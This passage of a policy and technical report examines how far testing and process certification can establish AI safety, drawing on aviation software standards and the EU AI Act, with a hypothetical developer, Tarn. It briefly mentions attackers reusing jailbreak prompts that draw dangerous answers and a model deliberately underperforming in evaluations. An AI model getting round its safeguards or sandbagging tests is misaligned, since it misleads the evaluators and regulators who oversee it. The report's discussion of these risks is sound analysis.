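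1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking natural logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*.
4. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean sessions, the bound is 0.3 per cent, which allows 3,000 failures in a million comparable uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, Tarn would need three million sessions without a failure.

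Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. Without other evidence, the observer would have to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program an even chance of surviving a billion more.

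All this assumes that real uses resemble the test sessions and fail independently. The independence assumption can be false even within the test. If Tarn's 1,000 sessions were 100 scenarios repeated ten times, and Tarn-4 behaved identically in every repeat, Tarn would have only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3 per cent.

Attackers violate the assumption more seriously. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer from Tarn-4. A test of 1,000 random prompts would miss the problem 99 per cent of the time, and ordinary customers would seldom come across it. An attacker keeps searching until a prompt works, then reuses it and posts it online. Failures then occur in clusters, and the failure rate among people who have seen the post may be close to 100 per cent. The average over random prompts doesn't predict that rate, even though the average was correct.

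Tarn's ordinary customers also create a new environment whenever they connect the model to a new tool. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that no method existed for converting reliability in one environment into reliability in another. Changing the model causes a similar problem, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the changed program for a long time without trouble. If Tarn retrains Tarn-4, it can't simply count the thousand clean sessions toward the new version.

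### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper on harmful replies, uses importance sampling to measure rare failures with fewer samples. The tester draws replies from a source that produces failures more often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples drawn this way mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

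*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. While the model writes many replies at once, the method periodically shifts effort towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in a failure. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal states, so an outside auditor would need more access than an ordinary customer has.

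These estimates also rest on assumptions. One method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses a model's internal states, and its theoretical guarantee holds only as far as the assumed distribution of those states matches the real one. The paper recommends choosing a method according to how serious each kind of error would be. Someone auditing for a catastrophe may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk, while someone who must handle many false alarms may want a less biased one.

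*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how the risk of an unwanted behaviour grows with the number of queries a model receives. It measures how likely each test query is to draw out the behaviour, then extrapolates from the pattern among the most dangerous queries. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. Developers can make this assumption more plausible by building the test from real usage or a small trial release, and by updating the forecast after launch.

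These methods could greatly reduce the resources a good test needs. They apply to failures that somebody has already defined and can recognise, and the tester still has to decide which prompts the estimate should cover. A tenfold reduction in resources doesn't help with a kind of attack that isn't in the test.

### Why aviation couldn't rely on testing

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of rare failures decades ago. Regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of an aircraft type. Engineers commonly take this to mean a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

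*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure of one failure in a billion hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten possible catastrophic failures, the aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures. If we are to expect none of them in ten million hours, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

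Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 systems running in parallel.

Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. As total testing time grew almost twelvefold, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

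Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't establish independence. Two versions might fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts, and a century of testing could still pass without a joint failure. There is the same reason to doubt that Tarn's model and the filter around it fail independently.

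A developer's track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and then sees it produce *n* products, all of which meet their reliability requirement. They give the chance that the next product will meet the requirement as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. That is a good record for many purposes, but it leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next flight-control program isn't reliable enough. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini conclude the improvement is not dramatic.

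### How DO-178C certifies aircraft software

DO-178C is the guidance that manufacturers normally follow to get aircraft software approved. It sets objectives for how they plan, write, check and document the software, but doesn't require them to demonstrate a failure rate. The number and strictness of the objectives grow with the harm that a failure could cause.

Before the objectives apply, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft has to establish the worst effect the software could have, which determines the software's level. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), applicants should satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce records that show they have done so. The table gives Rushby's figures for DO-178B, the previous edition. DO-178C updated that edition without substantially revising it, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018).

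| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | Not given | 28 |
| E | None | Not given | 0 |

At the higher levels, people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. At Level A, engineers must also measure whether tests written from the software's requirements have thoroughly exercised the decisions in the code. If the tests never run part of the code, either the requirements lack detail or the program contains something they don't call for. Many of DO-178C's objectives therefore involve examining the software itself, although people describe the standard as process-based.

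However, the guidance largely takes the requirements as given. Holloway and Graydon, who set out the reasoning behind it, found that it relies fundamentally on the requirements for the wider system and on the separate safety process. If those requirements are wrong, software that satisfies every objective will still reliably do the wrong thing.

### From "we can't test enough" to "certify the process"

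The case for certifying critical software by its process can be written as follows:

1. Software that could cause a catastrophe must fail extremely rarely.
2. Nobody can test the finished software for long enough to show that it does.
3. No other examination of the finished software can show it either.
4. Certain development practices make dangerous faults less likely.
5. An independent checker can confirm that a developer followed those practices.
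6. Therefore, regulators should approve the software if the developer followed them.

These premises do not establish the conclusion. They show that process evidence is useful, but a practice can make faults less likely without making them rare enough. The conclusion would follow only if premise 4 meant that the practices make catastrophic failure as rare as premise 1 requires, and aviation has no direct measurement of that.

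Littlewood and Strigini accept the limits of testing but criticize how aviation regulators respond to them. In their summary, regulators require a very low failure probability, find that nobody can prove it, and therefore adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They say regulators could instead decide not to use the software, openly accept a weaker claim, or design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need nearly perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which led designers to add separate safety mechanisms.

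Premise 4 has a better version, which starts from a puzzle Rushby notes in the aviation levels. The tolerable failure rates fall as the danger increases, but the objectives all concern correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. One answer is that completely correct software never fails. If careful work makes it 99 per cent likely that a program has no faults, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs.

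Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, endorse this way of reading process evidence. They argue that good practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, but not for any particular failure rate above zero. This makes the argument for process much more sensible, though someone still has to justify the 99 per cent.

### The critics' case

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by a committee advising the US government, found too little data to justify any such figure. The committee concluded that nobody should declare software dependable because of the method used to build it, and called claims of extraordinary dependability on that basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

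A study of aviation software compared programs certified to Level A with programs certified to Level B and found no discernible difference in the remaining faults, some of which were serious and safety-related. The main difference between the levels was that Level A required extra testing of the code's decisions. In a survey, 59 per cent of respondents said this testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12 per cent said it never did. These results count against one expensive requirement. They don't show that the many requirements common to both levels are useless, because the study included no uncertified software.

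The committee was harsher about security certification. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 through the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which evaluators mostly review a product's security features and documents. A later version, Windows Server 2003, had about half as many critical vulnerabilities in use, before anyone had evaluated it under the scheme. Microsoft credited the improvement to threat modelling and tools that search code for errors, work in which a committee member had taken part.

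Those are also development practices, so process still mattered in the Windows example. But the certificate didn't measure the practices that improved Microsoft's software, so an auditor could have found the certified process in perfect order and missed them.

Instead of prescribing methods, the National Research Council committee wanted developers to state explicitly what their software would do and under what conditions, and to support this with evidence that outsiders could assess. This is close to a safety case. The evidence would combine testing with analysis of the system, but the committee still considered process essential. Only a disciplined process can show that the software in use is the same software the developer tested, which in an AI evaluation is the claim of identity.

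In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) contrast how regulators assess baby walkers and pacemaker software. To find out whether a baby walker tips over, a regulator has someone pull on it and measure the force. For a pacemaker, which is far more dangerous, the regulator relies on generic standards for how the maker writes software. They liken this to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. They argue that a process-based guarantee is a statistical claim about all the products of a process, so a patient learns little from it about their own pacemaker.

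That last objection is weaker than they suggest. Doctors prescribe drugs on statistical evidence about other patients, which is good evidence because large trials have counted the outcomes. Hardly anyone has counted the outcomes of software development practices. If regulators knew how often each practice had led to a dangerous product, a process certificate could justify a definite level of confidence.

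Wassyng and colleagues also explain why certifiers shifted towards assessing process. Experts don't agree on what to measure in a software product, and a small change in input can produce a completely different result. An engineer who has tested a bridge with a heavy lorry can be fairly confident that it will hold a lighter one, but this reasoning doesn't work for a program. Certifiers therefore turned to layers of supporting evidence.

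Product tests can miss the danger too. The static tipping tests for baby walkers couldn't show whether a baby would roll down a flight of stairs, and Canada eventually banned the walkers. Wassyng and colleagues want certifiers to concentrate on products but would still require developers to produce an agreed set of documents during development. The National Academies recorded some consensus on a similar position at a workshop for the study that led to the 2007 report, that certification needs both product and process evidence and that process evidence comes second.

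### The defenders' reply

Defenders of aviation's approach can point to its results. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Computerised ground warnings had also largely eliminated accidents in which a disoriented crew flies a working aircraft into a hillside. Such accidents had caused half of all aviation deaths. A regulator who refused all software that couldn't be proved safe would have lost that benefit.

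The record now includes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe. The crashes give little reason to doubt that DO-178C produces correct code, but they are strong evidence that correct code isn't enough to make an aircraft safe.

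It is hard to tell how much of aviation's success comes from the guidance. Rushby thinks the guidance works, but he also lists several other conditions that help. Investigators study every accident thoroughly, and what they learn shapes later standards. Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. The few companies that make aircraft systems have long experience and work closely with the aircraft manufacturers. Engineers employed by the companies and approved by the FAA do much of the official oversight, an arrangement that could easily go wrong in an industry with weaker habits.

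The National Research Council also credits aviation's safety culture for most of the record, but adds that much of the standards' benefit may come from the culture they encourage. This is a serious point in favour of process certification, because a requirement that rarely catches an error directly may still make people more careful. Comparing the faults found at Levels A and B would miss any benefit that had spread across the whole company. But a company can also adopt the paperwork without the culture, and the certificate may look the same.

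### Which premises hold for trained models

For the worst harms, AI models need to fail as rarely as aircraft software. If Tarn-4 handles ten million sessions a day, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance per session would happen about once every hundred days. But nobody can yet repeat Rushby's calculation for Tarn-4, because customers can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and the harm depends on the use. Aviation engineers know what each system does on a particular aircraft and can list the ways it might cause a crash.

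Testing can't establish such rarity for models either, although time is a smaller obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli because Tarn can run thousands of copies at once. By the rule of three, a bound of one in a billion requires three billion clean sessions, which is only 300 days of Tarn-4's ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had likewise made very long simulated tests of conventional software possible. The doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the grader can recognise a failure. If Tarn's grader always misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, three billion clean sessions provide no evidence about how rare those answers are.

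The other ways of examining a finished product are also weaker for a trained model. Engineers can read conventional code and sometimes prove that it meets a precise specification. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside Tarn-4 line by line, and "gives no serious help to a cyberattacker" isn't a precise specification. The proofs described earlier can show that a computation ran correctly, but not whether the model would give a cyberattacker serious help.

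The premise that known practices make dangerous faults rare carries over least well. DO-178C has developers trace each requirement to the corresponding code and tests, but a trained model's requirements can't be traced to particular pieces of code. The argument from perfection also fails, because it depends on a realistic chance that the software has no faults, and today's models are known to have some. For example, some attempts to talk OpenAI's Astra out of its refusals still succeed.

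Process evidence about a model therefore has to support a claim about how often it fails, a kind of claim that Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice couldn't support by itself. AI companies have had little time to build the record of practices and failures needed to support it, and each new model differs from the last in ways that matter. Ten harmless predecessors would therefore justify less confidence than the 92 per cent the formula gives.

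An auditor's confirmation that Tarn followed its stated practices still has some value. In the worked example, careful development would lower the prior chance that a model is unsafe. If it halved that chance from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance that the model is unsafe after a verified pass on the original test would be 3.4 per cent instead of 7.3. That reduction is larger than the one from verifying the run. But the halving is an assumption, and a certificate that Tarn followed its development process doesn't show a customer whether the assumption is justified.

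Littlewood and Strigini's advice to rely less on the software may be more useful for AI than the argument for certifying process. Tarn could release Tarn-4 to a small group of customers, watch for failures, and widen access as evidence accumulates. At ten million sessions a day, it would soon have far more evidence than any laboratory test could provide. This approach suits harms that are limited and easy to notice, but not a harm so large that one occurrence would be too many. Tarn would need to guard against such a harm with barriers that still work when the model fails, such as keeping the model off the networks that control power stations.

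## What the EU AI Act certifies

The EU AI Act, like aviation regulation, determines how far regulators rely on evidence about process. A company must complete a conformity assessment before it can sell an AI system in the EU for certain sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk. In July 2026, another law, the Digital Omnibus, changed several of the procedures and postponed their start date, and many older guides are therefore wrong.

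Three of Tarn's products illustrate the rules. Tarn Hire ranks job applicants, Tarn Match picks out faces in crowds, and Tarn-4 is the general-purpose model both are built on. Under the Act, hiring and face recognition are high-risk uses. Tarn-4 falls under a separate part of the Act with its own rules on evaluation.

### Requirements for the system and for the company

Articles 8 to 15 contain the substantive requirements for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. The amended Article 9 requires the provider (the company that puts its name on the system) to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce those risks and test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. The remaining risk must be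 one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 gives no figure for the thresholds or the remaining risk, and it doesn't specify who judges whether that risk is acceptable.

Article 10 requires representative data. It also covers the provider's assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which is a question of construct validity. If Tarn trained Tarn Hire on records of past promotions, it would have to state its assumption that promotion indicates ability. Articles 11 to 14 cover technical documentation, logs, instructions for customers and human oversight. With a system like Tarn Match, two qualified people must usually confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

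Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a performance standard. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Commission's official online text, *Article 15*, gives no figure for any of these. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement. So if Tarn found that Tarn Hire agreed with experienced recruiters 81 per cent of the time, it would have to tell its customers, but it could not determine from Article 15 whether 81 per cent was enough.

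Article 17 requires the company to have a quality-management system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation", documented in written policies, procedures and instructions, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System* sets out. The system must include a strategy for regulatory compliance. Tarn could meet the part of Article 17 that covers measuring accuracy by writing a sensible procedure and following it, but it would still fail Article 15 if Tarn Hire ranked applicants badly.

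Articles 9 to 11 also require procedures and documents, so the numbering does not cleanly separate these requirements from those on the system's behaviour. The requirements on behaviour are mainly in Article 15 and in the rules on logging and human control.

### Internal control and the notified body

Article 43 offers two procedures for systems that no other product law covers. Under one of them, internal control, the provider assesses itself, and no outsider has to check its work. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists the steps. Tarn would check its quality-management system against Article 17 and examine its technical documentation to assess whether Tarn Hire meets Articles 8 to 15. It would also confirm that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. Then it would sign a declaration and attach the CE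 mark, which is a maker's claim that its product meets the relevant EU laws.

Tarn would need test results because Article 9 requires testing before sale, but Annex VI doesn't require Tarn to run a new test at this stage.

The second procedure brings in a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessment of Tarn Match would go as follows:

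1. Tarn sends the notified body the documents describing its quality-management system, with a list of the AI systems it covers.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality-management system meets Article 17.
3. Tarn applies separately for an assessment of Tarn Match's technical documentation.
4. The notified body examines the documentation, with full access to the training and testing data where it needs them.
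5. If it finds that Tarn Match conforms to Articles 8 to 15, it issues a certificate. Otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons.
6. It audits the quality-management system periodically and may run further tests on Tarn Match during those audits.
7. Tarn reports any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether Tarn Match needs a new assessment.

At the fifth step, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The name is accurate because the body normally reaches its conclusion about the system by reading the provider's documentation.

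While examining the documents, the notified body may also ask Tarn for more evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with Tarn's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have failed. Since it can test the system without this access, the restriction presumably matters most for methods that need the model's internals, such as the estimates of rare failures that use its internal states.

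Annex VII therefore provides for substantive safety evidence from an outside assessor, but only if the assessor first doubts the provider's own evidence. That takes competence and some confidence. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that notified bodies lack the kind of accepted, concrete methods for assessing AI safety components that they have for conventional software. Without an accepted method, an assessor will find it hard to tell a paying client that its tests are inadequate.

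### Which systems an outsider assesses, and when

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the routes in detail. Of the eight areas of high-risk use listed in Annex III, only biometrics can involve a notified body under the Act's own procedures. The table combines the paper's account with the changes and dates in the amending law.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Rules apply from |
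|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, in other cases | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I, Section A) | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
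| Cars, aircraft and now machinery (Annex I, Section B) | The product law alone | Depends on the product law |

Tarn could therefore certify Tarn Hire by itself, however many people's careers it affected. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses. According to the text that activeMind.legal reproduces, the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

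If a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions needs an outside assessment, a government regulator does it instead of a notified body (Springlex, 2024). Other providers may choose any notified body, and critics have long objected to letting private firms assess the companies that hire them. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, which supervises AI within the Commission, becomes responsible for assessing Tarn Match because Tarn makes both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. Tarn still pays for the assessment, which the Commission must delegate to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately if it does the work badly.

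The original EU AI Act let some manufacturers have their product assessed without an audit of their quality-management system. The Commission proposed adding the audit, but also deleting the provisions under which assessors examine an AI system's documentation and run tests. Some product laws offer a procedure based entirely on quality assurance, so a manufacturer using it could have had its organisation assessed without anyone examining the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, warned that the proposal would leave some AI systems unexamined while fixing the missing audits.

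The adopted text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires both, and Jacobs and colleagues give good reasons for wanting both. A single inspection of an opaque or continually learning system can't show how it will behave later, so it matters how the company handles unexpected changes. But only checks over time can show whether the company follows its procedures and whether the system still meets the law. On this reasoning, internal control is the weak point because it includes no continuing outside surveillance of the quality-management system.

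Nobody needs these certificates yet, because the rules for Annex III systems, originally due to apply in August 2026, now start in December 2027. Systems already on sale before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Tarn launches Tarn Hire in 2027 before the rules start and doesn't significantly change its design, it may never have to assess the system under the Act.

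### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A company that has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy will want more detailed instructions. The EU normally supplies them through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission then cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show for themselves that their system meets the requirements.

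A system presumed to comply with the Act can still be dangerous. Article 82 lets national authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Providers of biometric systems who have fully applied the standards can also choose internal control instead of outside assessment. Good standards could therefore reduce the number of systems that outsiders examine.

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October.

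The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, distributed by iTeh Standards, treats quality as meeting every requirement that the Act places on providers. The standard therefore depends on requirements it doesn't supply. If the Act requires appropriate accuracy, a quality system must reliably deliver it, but Tarn still has to find out what level of accuracy is appropriate.

Most of the draft's clauses would be familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO 9001, the general quality standard. Tarn would identify the rules that apply to it, write a compliance strategy, assign responsibilities and make sure its staff are competent. Other clauses cover design, data, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Testing the AI system falls under the clause on verification and validation, which takes up about one page of a document of more than fifty. A later clause,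 "Performance evaluation", covers reviewing and improving the management system. An annex covers consulting people about effects on their fundamental rights, which is outside the scope of ISO 9001.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft of EN 18286 as turning Article 17 into controls that companies can implement and audit. This helps companies, and probably auditors. CEN-CENELEC, which published the standard, says it "changes everything".

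The standard's own annex on its legal effect is much narrower, linking EN 18286 only to Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1) of the Act. That sentence requires providers to write the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The annex leaves out the next sentence, which requires the documentation to demonstrate the system's compliance.

Even the link to Article 17 is open to challenge. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15) and for the obligations on general-purpose models. Article 17 is in Section 3, which Article 40(1) doesn't name. The European Commission's request for the standards likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. A lawyer could argue that legislators who named the obligations on general-purpose models would also have named Section 3 if they had meant to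 include it. Article 40(1) also refers to systems and models that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 is a standard for companies.

On the other hand, the Commission asked for EN 18286 and then cited it, which would have little point if the citation had almost no effect. The Omnibus also adds a passage to Article 40(2) telling the Commission to request standards that facilitate the presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3. Lawmakers evidently thought the presumption could cover Article 17, but they did not amend Article 40(1). A court could decide either way. Even without a formal presumption, Tarn would have good evidence that it complied with Article 17. Neither reading would give it a presumption that Tarn Match is accurate or robust.

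That presumption would have to come from companion standards, including those on risk management and on accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 was finished first, so when it appeared in July 2026, no published companion standard set a threshold for acceptable error or risk. The German electrotechnical association VDE describes another forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, as a framework for the assessments themselves. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators give late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than they expected.

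### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Critics doubt that these standards should settle the matter even when they are ready. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. Suppose, for example, that Tarn Hire wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified women and 9 per cent of qualified men. Engineers can specify how to measure the gap and how large a sample Tarn needs, but they have no special authority to decide whether three percentage points is a tolerable amount of unfairness, or whether Tarn should accept more mistakes overall to close the gap. Elected legislators could decide that, and job applicants would want a say.

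The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined how open and inclusive the drafting of the AI standards is. The European Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard and cites only those it assesses positively. This review is a safeguard against a standard that ignores the law, but it is less useful when a standard lets each company decide what level is "appropriate", because the law uses the same word and gives the Commission little else to check the standard against.

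Defenders of the Act's approach can reply that any single number would be wrong for most uses. Suppose Tarn Match wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A station that compares 50,000 travellers a day with a list of ten missing people should expect about 50 false matches a day, which staff could check. With a list of 10,000 names, it should expect about 50,000, or one for every traveller. The system would be useful with the shorter list but useless, or oppressive, with the longer one, even though its error rate is the same.

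Numerical thresholds also go out of date. A minimum refusal rate set to be difficult for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have been easy for Astra to meet, because Astra refuses far more of the attempts to get around its safeguards. Article 8 instead takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which can rise without a new law. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* develops this kind of approach, in which the required precautions grow with the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

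These are good arguments against one threshold for all high-risk AI, but they are weaker against separate limits for narrow uses, set with a revision date. One example is a maximum number of false matches per day for face recognition in stations. Such a limit would also give an assessor a fixed standard to test against. Without one, a notified body reviewing Tarn's reasoning may decide what is acceptable for Tarn Match, but Tarn itself decides for Tarn Hire, at least until a regulator objects.

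Article 9 limits that freedom a little, because the provider has to define its thresholds before testing. If Tarn sets a limit of two percentage points on the gap between men and women and then measures three, it can't honestly declare three acceptable afterwards. An auditor can check whether the threshold is dated before the test.

### General-purpose models

The provider of a hiring tool can test it for its intended purpose. Tarn-4 can be used for almost any purpose, and the procedures above don't assess whether it could help a cyberattacker. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These models don't need to be assessed by a notified body and don't carry a CE mark.

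Article 55 instead directly requires the provider to evaluate the model. If Tarn-4 is in the group, Tarn must test it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Tarn must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 55 therefore requires substantive safety evidence, whereas a company could satisfy much of Article 17 by having good procedures for producing it. But Article 55 sets no pass mark and doesn't require an outsider to take part.

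The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They can also skip them if they searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

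The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also lets a company go without them if its terms of access put evaluators off. The Code is more demanding on elicitation. Under it, testers should match the effort that realistic attackers could make and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. An auditor applying it to Tarn would have to ask whether two days of work on the prompts resembled what a determined attacker would do. Signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, in terms of measurable levels of capability.

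Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Article 55 and publish whether it finds them adequate.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. The Office may do this when the information it has gathered from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in its guide to the Act that the Office can also request corrective measures and impose sanctions.

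A notified body must exhaust other means of assessment before it can access the model itself. The AI Office faces no such condition when it investigates a systemic risk, and it doesn't depend on Tarn for fees. But a notified body must complete its assessment before a system goes on sale. The AI Office can choose whether to evaluate a model, so a model can reach the public without any evaluation by the Office.

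### The Act and the six claims

The table shows how far each instrument goes towards establishing the six claims between a test result and a verdict of safety.

| Instrument | Identity, execution and reporting | Measurement and transfer | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Logs, documentation and declared accuracy leave records to check | Representative data, testing before sale and attention to foreseeable misuse | Required, without a figure |
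| Article 17 and EN 18286 | Procedures for keeping the records | Procedures for testing and monitoring, whatever the results | No limit on risk |
| Internal control (Annex VI) | Provider checks its own records | Provider judges its own evidence | Provider decides |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Outsider checks documents and data | Outsider reviews the tests, and runs its own if dissatisfied | Outsider reviews the provider's judgement |
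| Article 55 and the Code | Provider documents its tests | Provider tests the model, and outsiders usually do too if it has signed the Code | Provider sets the criteria |
| AI Office evaluation (Article 92) | Office can confirm which model it is testing and run the tests itself | Office can design its own tests | Commission can demand changes |

Annex VII does not require the strongest technical checks available. A certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, but this need not include a hash of everything that affects the system's behaviour, which would identify it almost perfectly. The annex also doesn't require a signed record of the test runs. A notified body could request both as further evidence under its existing powers.

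Transfer is harder, because no assessment before sale can fully establish how a system will perform in use. The Act addresses this mainly through Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance after sale. For Tarn Hire, that might mean following up a sample of rejected applicants to see how they did elsewhere. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

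## What certified management systems have and have not prevented

Nobody can yet compare the harm done by AI developers with and without management-system certificates, because the certificates are too new and no authority counts the harm. But for decades companies have held similar certificates for quality (ISO 9001), environmental management (ISO 14001) and safety at work (OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001). Like ISO/IEC 42001, these standards require a company to have certain procedures and leave the level of performance largely to the company. Researchers can check whether certified factories injured fewer workers or released less pollution.

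### Injuries before and after certification

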